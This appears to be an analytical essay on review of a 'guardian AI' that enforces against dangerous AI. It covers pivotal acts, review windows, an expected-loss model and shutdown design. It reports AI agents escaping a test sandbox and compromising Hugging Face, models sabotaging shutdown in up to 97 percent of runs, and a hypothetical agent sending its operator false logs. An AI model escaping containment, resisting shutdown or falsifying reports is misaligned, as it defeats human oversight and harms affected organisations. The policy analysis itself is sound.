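# Irreversible and instantaneous enforcement by a guardian AI, and when its actions can be reviewed

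## What a guardian AI might do and why the timing of review matters

A guardian AI is a proposed AI system with the power to prevent certain catastrophes, by force or by technical control, and no mandate to interfere with people otherwise. The usual example is a catastrophe caused by another AI that escapes its makers' control or is built as a weapon. A guardian might halt the training run producing the dangerous system, disable the chips it needs, or destroy the laboratory. The target is the laboratory, firm or state that the guardian acts against.

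Courts, regulators and armed forces have long had to decide whether to review a forcible act before, during or after it happens. A guardian AI would make this problem unusually hard. Police who seize the wrong computer can return it, and a court can order them to. But if a system acts within seconds and nobody can reverse what it does, its target has no hearing beforehand and no remedy afterwards. Nobody has built a guardian AI, so all the evidence is by analogy, from the practice of these institutions and the behaviour of present AI systems.

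### The proposals

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, imagined a superintelligent AI, which he called the Sysop, serving as a single operating system for the whole Solar System. He argued, roughly, that if every community had its own superintelligence, sooner or later one of them would attack everyone who lacked perfect defences, or torture its own inhabitants behind defences that no outsider could break. One system underneath all the others could refuse to carry out such acts. In his illustration, a resident can do as he likes with the matter he owns, but if he tries to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, he gets an "illegal operation" error.

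Yudkowsky describes no appeal against that error. The lack of an appeal matters less in a single case, because a refusal destroys nothing. The resident keeps his matter and could try again if the Sysop's assessment changed. But if the assessment stays wrong, nobody has the standing or the power to overrule it.

A decade later the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed something more modest. His Nanny would be perhaps as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, and would have worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots. It would hold back dangerous technology and hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. The delay would give people time to work out what kind of Singularity they wanted. The Singularity is the stage at which machines far more intelligent than people take over technological progress. Goertzel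 (2012), in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also allowed for a version that would prevent the Singularity for good.

Two of the Nanny's built-in goals resemble review, but neither gives the target a way to appeal. The first is a strong inhibition against acts whose results a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of them in advance. The Nanny would predict what people would think, without holding a vote, and the rule would not protect a small, unpopular laboratory if most people were glad to see it shut. The second goal is to stay open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it is misreading its own goals. The Nanny itself would judge those suggestions, and Goertzel admits that it might misinterpret even the instruction to keep an open mind.

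That admission bears on an objection by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. According to the *Nanny AI* entry on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, they argue that building a safe Nanny would require solving most or all of the problems that a fully friendly AI poses. If they are right, the builders would be switching on a powerful enforcer while unsure of its goals, and that is when an outside reviewer would be most useful.

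In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished between genies and sovereigns. A genie carries out one command and then waits for the next, while a sovereign pursues an open-ended mandate without further orders. The Sysop and the Nanny are both sovereigns. A genie pauses only after it acts, so if it is ordered to flatten a laboratory, the pause comes too late for a review to save the laboratory. Bostrom also considered a genie that predicts the outcome and asks for confirmation before it proceeds, and he noted that designers could give a sovereign the same feature.

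A guardian might also work inside a police force. Under preventive policing, a state would watch its citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who begins preparing an act of mass destruction. In one imagined version, everybody wears cameras and microphones, software flags suspicious behaviour, and a human officer reviews the recording before deciding whether to ask questions, send a patrol or make an arrest. This version at least includes a human check before enforcement, but the officer works for the enforcer and hears the wearer's side only if he or she asks for it.

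### Pivotal acts

The Sysop and the Nanny keep watch for a long time, whereas Yudkowsky's later idea of a pivotal act concentrates enforcement in a single act large enough to prevent everyone else from building dangerous AI. The usual example is an AI that melts the world's graphics processors, the chips on which companies train their models. This is only an illustration, and it is incomplete because factories could make new chips. The AI would also have to prevent that, so its role would begin to resemble the long-term watch of the Sysop and the Nanny.

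In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Andrew Critch (2022) objected to planning such acts. He was responding to people who believed that the only way, or the best way, to reduce the risk of human extinction was for one team with a safe and very capable AI to shut down all rival projects by force. Critch thought their arguments were flawed. Separately, he argued that this conclusion harms the institutions that adopt it, even if they never act on it. For example, a rival that expects a forcible shutdown has reason to hurry, hide its work or seek military protection, and each of these makes it harder to stop later.

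In a sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposed that many people and institutions bring about the change through many acts. He conceded that this requires more coordination, but expected it to involve less extreme risk-taking. He still agreed with Yudkowsky that nobody has found an act that is weak enough for an AI to perform safely, strong enough to prevent another AI from destroying the world a year later, and beyond what people can already do without AI.

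Defenders of the pivotal act answered with the example of gain-of-function research, experiments that can make pathogens more dangerous. Governments had received warnings and regulatory proposals but had still not jointly banned it. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether institutions can act in time, but it is also about review. When several institutions must each do their part, any of them can examine the evidence and refuse, whereas a lone team performing a pivotal act makes one decision that no outsider reviews until the act has changed the world.

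### From detection to review

An enforcer detects a sign of danger, decides that it justifies action, and acts, and then the act takes effect. Review can come at any point after detection, and its timing determines what it can accomplish. Reviewers who see the evidence before the enforcer acts can forbid the act, and a rule that requires their permission is called prior authorization. Reviewers who come in later, while the effects are still reversible, can order the enforcer to undo them. Once the effects are permanent, reviewers can't undo a wrongful act, but they can award compensation, punish whoever was at fault and change the rules for future cases.

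Suppose a guardian AI detects at noon that a model in training will be able to copy itself out of its laboratory at 6 p.m., and that any method of stopping it takes an hour. The guardian must begin by 5 p.m. The review window is the time between detection and the latest moment the guardian can begin, which here is five hours. If the guardian plans to bomb the building, a review must finish within that window to save an innocent laboratory. If it plans to cut the power and preserve the data, judges can meet the following week and still restore the laboratory. Their deadline then depends on how long the laboratory can survive being idle.

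Destruction can also make the action harder to review, because a bomb removes the best evidence of whether the danger was real: the stored model, the logs and the staff who could explain them. Existing rules give little help with this problem. *The Law of Stop*, by the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026), surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system, and none gave a complete account of how to coordinate the stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume.

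A guardian that intends to destroy the source of an attack also has to identify that source, which defenders who only shut out an intruder don't need to do. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Perez, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A guardian facing a danger that develops within hours might not have four days to find the source.

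### What a later decision can restore

Suspending a training run is the mildest of a guardian's options if someone has saved the state of the run, because the developer can then restart from the saved copy. The developer still loses the computation done since the last save, pays for idle machines and, probably worst, loses some of its lead over competitors, since no order can restore the lost time.

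A dispute in June 2026 gives a rough idea of the losses involved, although it concerned models already in use. On June 12 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and contested the order. According to Perez, access returned in stages, ending with a worldwide release on July 1, after the company had trained a filter to block the method of bypassing its safeguards that had worried the government. Users lost access for up to nineteen days, but the models themselves were not damaged.

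Whether disabling chips can be reversed depends on the method. A guardian can unlock chips it has locked. If it burns them out, a court can order someone to pay for replacements, but making them takes factory capacity, and the target may wait months for hardware that its rivals already have. Other people may also suffer, because a data centre often serves many customers, and the chips that train a suspect model one week may run somebody else's business the next.

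If a guardian AI destroys a laboratory with people in it, a later review cannot undo the worst of the harm. An insurer can pay for the building, but nobody can restore the dead, or a model whose only copy was there. Even the most careful inquiry can offer the families only a finding and some money. The attack may also fail to stop the AI system. Perez points out that a stop at one place may leave a system running elsewhere, so a guardian could kill everyone in the building and still miss a copy on a server abroad.

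### Speed and permanence

A guardian's speed and the permanence of its acts are separate problems. Yudkowsky, for example, described a safeguard that is extremely fast but almost wholly reversible. An AI that improves its own code would carry a counter of its improvements. If a normal day brings 1,000 and the counter reaches 50,000 within 24 hours, the system pages the programmers, saves its state and shuts down. It checks the counter at every improvement, because a fast machine could improve itself a great deal in an hour. Yudkowsky found immediate shutdown too drastic and preferred that the system merely stop improving itself at 50,000, then shut down at 51,000 if that failed. No human approves the stop while it happens, but the programmers review what the system has done the next morning and decide whether to restart it.

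An execution is the reverse case, because courts may spend fifteen years on appeals beforehand but cannot undo it afterwards. Some acts start out reversible but become irreversible during a long review. For example, a firm whose work a regulator suspends for two years may go bankrupt before it wins its case. A reversible stop can also have irreversible side effects. An escalator stopped by its red button can be restarted, but Perez notes that an unwarranted stop can injure the people riding on it.

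People can properly review a guardian AI's action afterward if it is reversible, or beforehand if it is slow. When an action is both instantaneous and irreversible, there is no time to authorize it beforehand, and later review is nearly useless to the target. The target's only protection is then whatever limits people placed on the guardian before it acted.

### Two permanent mistakes

There is a serious case for letting a guardian AI act irreversibly before anyone can review its decision. Yudkowsky argued that if a hostile AI of more than human intelligence got loose on the internet, humanity would lose everything, so any safeguard has to work before then. If he is right, a guardian that waits for review and acts too late makes a mistake as permanent as bombing the wrong laboratory but far larger in scale, and no court would be left to review it.

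The case for waiting is that destroying a laboratory kills people, while the catastrophe it is meant to prevent is only a forecast, and alarms about rare events are mostly false. Yudkowsky expected nearly every alert from his counter to be a false alarm. He accepted this because a false alarm meant only a night's work and a call to the programmers. If the same counter could launch a missile, most of its launches would be wrongful enforcement, meaning enforcement against targets that posed no danger of the relevant kind. How large and how likely the catastrophe must be before a guardian should stop waiting is a question for decision theory.

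People fail to act and act needlessly even with machinery far simpler than a guardian AI. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. Perez contrasts his death with the opposite failure, in which someone presses the button for no reason and hurts the riders. A rule that demands more proof before stopping the escalator will tend to prevent needless stops but lead to more deaths like his.

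On the available record, failing to stop present AI systems seems to be a bigger problem than stopping them wrongly. Perez had two language models classify some 1,400 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly eighty percent of the 1,213 that he retained. But a collection of harms will seldom include a harmless system that somebody shut down needlessly, so it can show how often stops fail to come and is little help in estimating how often they would be wrong. Wrongful acts by human agencies are better documented, because their targets sue. However, those agencies are slow, and anyone in them may refuse an order that looks mistaken, a check that a guardian AI acting alone would lack.

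## How long a guardian can afford to wait

The review window depends on how fast a danger grows, how early somebody recognises it and how long it takes to stop. Nobody has timed these for a catastrophic AI. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face is the best substitute so far, because both companies published dates, and sometimes exact minutes, for what their staff and the AI agents did.

### The July 2026 intrusion, day by day

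OpenAI's *Incident Technical Report* of August 2026 describes tests of its models' hacking ability in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The trouble had begun by June 27, when a monitoring tool alerted staff that something was scanning the internal network. They traced the scan to agents taking one of the tests. The agents were leaving each other messages on a server that supplied them with software. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

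A week later the agents' activity overloaded the server. OpenAI took it offline on July 5, blocked the weaknesses it had found, and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. According to the company, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the agents' message board or understand why it mattered.

The table starts from that point. Its sources are OpenAI's report, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and, for the exact times, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), which summarises Hugging Face's later reconstruction.

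| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| July 8 | Agents find a new way through the server to the public internet |
| July 9, 02:28 UTC | First action in Hugging Face's reconstruction (still July 8 in California) |
| July 11 | Agents run their first commands on Hugging Face's production machines |
| July 12 | Agents hold administrator rights over several clusters of machines |
| July 13, 14:14 UTC | Last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts network access |
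| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing which model was behind it |
| July 17 | OpenAI, a customer of Hugging Face, asks whether the intruder reached its data |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the two cases, informs Hugging Face and starts containing the agents |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |
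| July 23–29 | OpenAI shuts down the family of models involved, finding the last version on July 29 |

The attack lasted about four and a half days, but the decisive part took under thirteen hours, on a weekend. In that time the agents went from running commands on one machine to having administrator rights over several clusters.

People took longer. OpenAI needed a week after the last recorded action to recognise its own agents, and succeeded partly by luck. It had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the intruder had used them. He dates the companies' first contact a day earlier than OpenAI's report does. After recognising the agents, OpenAI took nine more days to find and shut down the last version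 of the models.

Both companies had earlier warnings. Several of Hugging Face's security tools detected signs of the attack, according to noze, but nobody connected them during the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response.

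The June 27 alert came two weeks before the agents ran their first command on Hugging Face's production machines, so there was time for a review, and in a sense one took place. The staff who let the test continue are the closest thing in this record to a reviewer who refuses a justified stop, and stopping would have done OpenAI no harm beyond interrupting a test. The pause in early July also helped little, because OpenAI restarted the tests before it understood what the agents had been doing.

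AI can shorten a review. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events and reconstructed the attack in hours, when it would usually have needed days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the attack code, so it switched to a model running on its own machines. A body that expects to review a guardian's alarms overnight would have to choose and test its AI tools beforehand.

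Outsiders have checked OpenAI's account of the attack more closely than its account of the response. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, the two organisations that examined the agents' behaviour, to look only at July 7 to 13. That excludes the June 27 alert and everything after July 13.

### The time a stop takes

A stop can be quick when the developer cooperates. In the June 2026 dispute over Anthropic's models, the government gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw its public model, according to an Axios report that Perez cites.

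In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) ask what US authorities could do if the developer would not or could not act. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut an AI system's electricity fast enough.

Cutting the grid supply is the last of six steps in their account because it is the least precise and most expensive. First, the developer or the firm using the system would have to notice the problem. Someone would then disconnect the system or cancel its credentials, and the developer would shut down the model. If that failed, the data centre's operator could close the facility, or network companies could cut its connections.

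They illustrate how the earlier steps might fail with a mid-sized firm that adapts a licensed model for commercial hacking and runs it on rented machines. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and creates new credentials for itself. It also sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring doesn't reveal any of this. The original developer has no control over the adapted copy. If the data centre's operator refuses to act, the authorities need a court order, which takes time.

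Cutting the grid supply might not stop the machines even then. Colgan and colleagues describe two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. US emergency powers over electricity also serve mainly to keep it flowing. *The President and the Power Grid*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, discusses a provision of the Federal Power Act that lets the Department of Energy order the "temporary" connection of power plants or transmission lines in an emergency. Bloomberg's *Top US Grid Gets OK to Divert Data Center Power to Households* (2026) reported that in January 2026 the energy secretary allowed the largest US grid operator to make data centres switch to backup generators during a cold snap. This was meant to free electricity for homes and hospitals, and data centres can keep computing on their own generators.

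These findings concern a moderately dangerous system on machines that somebody can locate. Colgan and colleagues do not consider a threat to civilisation, where officials might disregard the legal obstacles. They also concede that shutting down the machines would probably fail against an agent that can set itself up elsewhere faster than anyone can detect it and issue an order.

The longer a guardian takes to carry out a stop, the less time is left to review the decision beforehand. If its gentle methods are slow and its violent ones are fast, it therefore gets more time to deliberate by planning to use violence, unless someone makes the gentle methods faster.

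### Weeks to train, hours to copy

A large training run usually leaves time for review. The Chinese company DeepSeek wrote in its technical report on the model V3 (2024) that the main stage of training took slightly under two months on 2,048 chips. If a guardian found something alarming in the second week of such a run, a panel could hear from the developer and decide well before the run ended. The panel would have less time if the model became dangerous partway through, and developers cannot reliably predict when a model will gain a particular ability.

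Copying the finished model is much faster. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and at one byte each they fill about 670 gigabytes. A one-gigabit-per-second connection would transfer them in an hour and a half, and a connection ten times as fast would take nine minutes. A thief who slowed the transfer to a tenth of a gigabit per second to avoid notice would need about fifteen hours. Once a copy has left the laboratory, destroying the laboratory no longer removes the danger, and Perez notes that outsiders cannot readily confirm that anyone has deleted a model.

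A training run may last for weeks and still be hard to stop. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two arrangements that people often confuse. In distributed training, a company spreads a run over several data centres but coordinates it centrally, so an order to the company can end it. In decentralised training, many owners contribute chips over the internet, and some start-ups want to have no coordinator. If one machine drops out, the others reorganise and carry on.

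As of 2025 no project had fully achieved this. Start-ups had trained models of around 10 billion parameters across continents, but these performed worse than ordinary models of similar size. Kryś and colleagues also point out that running even a freely available model at scale requires specialised chips, usually in large clusters. So for now, a guardian would usually be able to find a data centre to act on.

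### Missed stops in the incident record

Most recorded AI harms are neither catastrophic nor especially fast, yet people rarely interrupt them. Perez had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. Each model worked without access to the other's answers. Perez used the database as it stood in May 2026, when it contained 1,480 incidents from 2003 onwards, and set 80 aside to develop his questions.

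They first judged whether AI was central to the harm and removed 187 incidents where it was not. For each remaining incident, they recorded what, if anything, had stopped the system and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez counted only stops that interrupted the system before the harm was complete. When a security robot in a California shopping mall ran into a small child and resumed its patrol, he recorded no stop, although the mall withdrew its robots within days.

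By this standard, 972 of the 1,213 remaining incidents had no stop. Of the other 241, companies withdrew their own systems in 76, government agencies intervened in 58, courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers in 34. Built-in technical cutoffs, which most resemble an instantaneous guardian, accounted for only 32.

In 340 of the unstopped cases, somebody could have stopped the system and did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either nobody had the authority to stop the system (506 cases) or nobody had built the technology to do it (126 cases). Among systems that act with little supervision, however, the technology was missing in 30 cases out of 35. A law that only gave a guardian permission to stop such systems would therefore not have helped in most of those cases.

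The coding was far from perfect. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80 percent of incidents and on whether a stop was feasible in about 60 percent. Because most incidents had no stop, the models would often agree by chance. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement, they scored 0.46 on the first question and 0.32 on the second. Perez settled disagreements by rules he had fixed beforehand. He also rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models agreed and changed five of them. These doubts affect the reasons behind missed stops more than the total, which would have risen to about 86 percent if he had resolved the contested cases the other way.

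The sample is a greater limitation. The database includes near misses as well as completed harms, but it is less likely to include cases where a stop quietly prevented harm. Anyone deciding how long a guardian should wait would also need the rate of false alarms, which the study cannot provide.

### A model of waiting

A simple calculation can show how the two errors trade off. Suppose an alarm has sounded and the guardian can destroy the target immediately, ask a reviewer first, or impose a hold while the reviewer decides. The numbers are invented, and only the relative size of the losses matters.

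| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | chance that the danger is real | 0.1 |
| H | loss if nobody stops a real danger | 10,000 |
| D | loss from destroying a harmless target | 100 |
| F | chance that a real danger passes the point of no return during review | varies |
| a | chance that the reviewer approves a wrongful act | 0.1 |
| b | chance that the reviewer refuses a justified act | 0.01 |
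| e | chance that a hold works | 0.95 |
| C | cost of the hold | 12 |

If the guardian acts at once, assume that it always stops a real danger. It then loses only when the target was harmless, and its expected cost is

(1 − p)D.

Reviewing first brings in two ways to lose H. A real danger may pass the point of no return during the review, with probability F. If it does not, the reviewer may still wrongly refuse permission, with probability b. There is also a chance that the reviewer approves the destruction of a harmless target. The total is

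p[F + (1 − F)b]H + (1 − p)aD.

A hold makes the danger less likely to mature in the meantime, which reduces F to (1 − e)F, but it adds C whether or not the danger was real.

F depends on the length of the review and on the hazard, the chance in each hour that a real danger gets beyond stopping. If the hazard is 1 percent per hour, F over a 24-hour review is 1 − 0.99²⁴, or about 21 percent. If it is 0.01 percent per hour, F is about 0.24 percent. The expected costs are then:

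| Hazard per hour | Destroy now | Review first | Hold, then review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 231 | 42 |
| 0.01% | 90 | 21 | 31 |

Reviewing without a hold leads to the smallest loss when the danger is slow, because a hold adds 12 to the loss and prevents very little. When the danger is fast, it is the worst choice, even worse than destroying the target without a review. The hold starts to prevent more loss than it adds at a hazard of roughly 0.05 percent per hour.

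By the same formulas, at a hazard of 1 percent per hour, waiting for a reviewer without a hold is better than immediate destruction only if the review takes less than about seven and a half hours. With a hold that adds a loss of 0.5 per hour, the guardian can wait about 85 hours before destruction becomes the better choice. At the slower hazard, it can wait a month without any hold. A limit of seven and a half hours would be hard to meet. Even with AI assistance, Hugging Face took hours just to reconstruct what had happened to its own machines, and OpenAI took a day after its July 19 alert to connect the alert with the intrusion.

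At the faster hazard, the hold is better than immediate destruction if it works at least about 72 percent of the time. It could cost five times as much and still be the best choice. Spending money on a hold that works tolerably well can therefore improve safety more than spending it on making the guardian strike faster.

The model leaves out a good deal. A real hazard may jump suddenly, for instance when a training run ends, and hurried reviewers probably make more mistakes than patient ones. Destruction can also fail because a copy survives elsewhere. If this happens one time in five, all the losses rise by roughly 155 to 200, but their order stays the same in both rows. Judges deciding whether to grant an interim injunction make a similar but rougher comparison of how much harm each possible mistake would do.

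### The value of keeping a choice open

In the 1970s, economists worked out the general reason for the hold's advantage. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land before anyone knows how much people will come to value it. Preserving the land keeps both choices open, while developing it permanently removes one. They showed that a planner who expects to learn more should count the loss of that choice against development, even if the planner is not averse to risk.

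In the same year, Claude Henry pointed out in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* that planners who ignore this will choose the irreversible option too often. Their mistake is to replace every uncertain quantity with its average and then decide as though they will learn nothing more.

A guardian could easily make Henry's mistake. In the example, leaving the laboratory alone for good has an expected loss of 1,000, from a one in ten chance of losing 10,000. Destroying it has an expected loss of 90, so a guardian that compares only these two options destroys it. But holding at the faster hazard has an expected loss of 42, so the opportunity to learn more before deciding is worth 48. Holding reduces the expected loss from wrongful destruction from 90 to 9, which more than offsets the loss from the hold itself and the added risk of catastrophe.

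Waiting for a review has value only if the review can change the decision. If the reviewer approves everything, the guardian uses resources to maintain the hold, runs a small risk that it fails, and destroys the laboratory anyway. The same is true if the review panel never has enough evidence to contradict the guardian, however much time it has.

Option value also does not always favour delay. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepted that people should pay something to keep their options open, but pointed out that both acting and waiting can have irreversible effects. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, which is a reason to cut emissions early, but a country cannot recover the money it spends on cutting them, which is a reason to wait until it knows more.

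Both mistakes a guardian can make are also permanent, so a rule against irreversible steps gives no guidance without an estimate of how soon each option will be lost. In the model, F is that estimate for the danger. A hold is attractive because it keeps both options open for a while, but in the example it fails to contain a real danger one time in twenty.

### Enormous stakes and repeated alarms

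These results assume that the catastrophe is 100 times as bad as wrongful destruction, but many people who worry about AI would put the ratio far higher. At the faster hazard, a real danger has about a 2.06 percent chance of going unstopped, either because the hold fails or because the reviewer wrongly refuses. The expected loss from holding is therefore 0.00206H + 21. Once H exceeds about 33,500, this is more than the 90 expected from immediate destruction, which then has the lowest expected loss.

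Faster review would help only up to a point. Even if the reviewer answered instantly, so that F was zero, destroying without review would be better once H exceeded 81,000. The only disadvantage of review would then be that the reviewer refuses 1 percent of justified acts. However rarely a reviewer makes that mistake, consulting the reviewer is too dangerous if the catastrophe is large enough.

There is a case for accepting this conclusion. If there were a one in ten chance that a laboratory was about to cause human extinction, and no other way to stop it, most people would probably want the guardian to act. A 10 percent risk is also far larger than the one in Pascal's mugging, a case Yudkowsky named in 2007, in which a stranger demands money and threatens a harm so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying.

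But the formula can also favor striking when the probability of catastrophe is far below 10 percent. Suppose a wrongful strike kills 100 people and the catastrophe would kill all eight billion. If the choice is between striking and doing nothing, striking has the lower expected death toll whenever the danger has more than about one chance in 80 million of being real. No guardian could have a long enough record to show that its estimates are accurate at that level. Its estimates could be wrong by a factor of a thousand without anyone, including the guardian, being able to tell, and it would end up striking at almost every alarm.

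But p is only the guardian's own estimate, and dangerous laboratories would be rare. Suppose there are 1,000 training runs in a year and one is dangerous. The guardian's detector catches a dangerous run 99 percent of the time and wrongly flags 5 percent of the harmless ones. It would raise about 51 alarms, of which about 50 would be false. With the original losses of 10,000 and 100, destroying all 51 targets still has a lower expected loss than ignoring the alarms. At a hazard of 1 percent per hour, the year's expected loss is about 5,000 if the guardian destroys every target immediately, and about 1,300 if it uses holds and review. Holding would cut the number of harmless laboratories destroyed from about 50 to about five.

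Even that comparison makes immediate destruction look better than it is, because it treats each strike as separate. After the first few, other laboratories would move, hide their work or arm themselves, as Critch's objection to pivotal acts suggests. This would make later alarms less reliable and later targets harder to stop. The guardian would also learn little from its mistakes, because it would have destroyed the evidence that could correct its estimates. If it held its targets instead of destroying them, reviewers could examine each one and record how often its alarms were justified. After a few dozen cases, people would have some reason to trust its estimates or to take away its power to destroy.

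More reliable holds and reviewers also raise the stakes at which waiting makes sense. If the hold failed one time in 200 instead of one in 20, and the reviewer refused one justified act in 1,000 instead of one in 100, the threshold at the faster hazard would rise from about 33,500 to about 333,000. Extinction would still exceed that threshold on almost any valuation, so greater reliability alone would not justify waiting when extinction is at stake.

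Sunstein's point about irreversibility on both sides matters more here. Immediate destruction looks best at enormous stakes only because the model leaves out the chance that a strike itself causes a catastrophe. A state might, for example, take the bombing of its laboratory as the start of a war. If each strike has a probability q of causing a disaster as large as the one the guardian fears, striking at once adds qH to the expected loss. Holding the target first adds only about a fifth as much, because most held targets are harmless and the reviewer usually spares them.

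With the example's other numbers, the hold is then better at every value of H if q exceeds about 1 in 400. Raising H no longer strengthens the case for immediate destruction, because it makes the war worse as well. To justify striking without review, the guardian's builders would have to show that the risk of starting such a war was below about 1 in 400, and nobody could credibly promise that about bombing a laboratory in a nuclear-armed state.

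## Triggers approved in advance

If a danger leaves no time for a hearing, people can hold the hearing earlier, when they write the rule that the guardian AI will follow. The rule must specify the trigger, how good the evidence of it must be, and what the guardian may do in response. Laboratories, governments and anyone else whom a mistake might hurt can argue about these terms for months. Once the rule is in force, the guardian acts as soon as the evidence meets the conditions, without asking anyone for approval.

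Suppose a draft rule lets the guardian halt any training run whose model can break into a hospital's computers during a test. A security firm might object that it trains such models to help hospitals find their own weaknesses. The drafters could then add a second condition, for instance that the model has also tried to leave its test environment. A cloud company might object to halting the run by cutting power to the whole building, because that would also stop its other customers' work.

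Nobody can argue about the facts of a case before it happens. If the guardian's sensors show a model copying itself, a laboratory that knows the copy is a routine backup has no chance to explain this before the guardian acts. A firm founded after the hearing also had no say in the rule. Advance approval therefore suits dangers that are easy to measure, where people disagree mainly about what to do about them.

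### How a chemical plant shuts itself down

Chemical plants and nuclear power stations have relied on triggers of this kind for decades, using equipment called safety instrumented systems. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems* describes such a system as a combination of sensors, logic solvers and final elements that takes a process to a safe state when specified conditions are violated.

Suppose a reactor vessel is overheating. A thermometer measures the temperature, and a controller compares it with a limit that engineers chose when they designed the plant. If the temperature is above the limit, the controller closes the valves that feed the reaction. The textbook chapter *Safety instrumented functions and systems* explains that this controller is separate from the one that runs the plant from day to day, so a fault in the ordinary controls need not disable the protection.

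The order of the steps matters because, as Perez notes, closing a valve or cutting the power at the wrong moment can cause the explosion or leak that the shutdown was meant to prevent. Operators must therefore analyse the plant's hazards in advance and explain in writing why its safeguards are good enough. Engineering standards also cover the shutdown equipment itself, including which conditions should trigger it, what it should then do and how dependable it has to be.

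The same steps could govern a training run. The conditions in the right-hand column are invented.

| Step | Chemical plant | Training run |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Thermometer separate from the ordinary controls | Tests of each saved version of the model, run by an outside body |
| Threshold | A temperature limit | The model copies itself to another machine in 3 of 100 trials |
| Logic | A separate controller compares the reading with the limit | The guardian confirms the result on a fresh copy of the model |
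| Ordered shutdown | Valves close in a set sequence | Cut outside connections, cancel scheduled tasks, save the run, stop the chips |
| Safe state | Reaction stopped, contents contained | Chips idle, saved copy sealed, nobody able to run it |

If the guardian stopped the chips before saving the run, it would destroy work that the developer might be entitled to get back. If it saved the run before cutting the connections, it would create a new copy that the model could steal. Cancelling tasks matters because, as Perez points out, a halted AI agent can leave behind jobs it has already scheduled and instructions it has already sent.

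The shutdown must also work without the model's cooperation. Perez cites experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs, even after researchers had told them to allow the shutdown. A guardian would therefore need to control the network connections and power in a way the model cannot alter. The guardian's own logic would also need protection. In 2017, investigators found malware designed to reprogram the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant, and they discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

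A safe state may not stay safe by itself. In 2013 an engineer parked an oil train overnight on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, relying partly on air brakes that needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. Firefighters responding to a fire in the locomotive shut off its engine, as their instructions required. The brakes slowly lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town, where fire and explosions killed 47 people. Similarly, someone would have to guard a sealed copy of a dangerous model for as long as it existed.

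In many plants, a loss of power or signal also starts the shutdown. A guardian could likewise halt a run when it lost contact with its sensors. But then anyone who cut the right cable could stop a competitor's work. People might accept that risk if the guardian only paused the run for a few hours, but they would hardly accept it if the guardian launched a missile.

The main weakness of the comparison is that a plant's owner can usually restart it after a needless shutdown, but nobody can restart a destroyed laboratory. Even so, engineers do worry about needless shutdowns, as ABB's *Essentials of Safety Instrumented Systems* acknowledges. A rule for a guardian could reduce this problem by listing several responses in order of severity. For example, it could rank disconnecting one chip below disconnecting a data centre, which does far more damage. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji,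 2026) advises officials to identify where an incident comes from and then choose the least disruptive action that will stop it.

### California's attempt to make developers state their conditions

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required AI developers to write their own shutdown rules. It passed both houses in August 2024, but the governor vetoed it on September 29. It would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train.

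Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly and to describe in detail the conditions under which it would do so. A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model itself and all copies and modified versions the developer controlled. The developer would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, review its safety protocol every year and hire an independent auditor.

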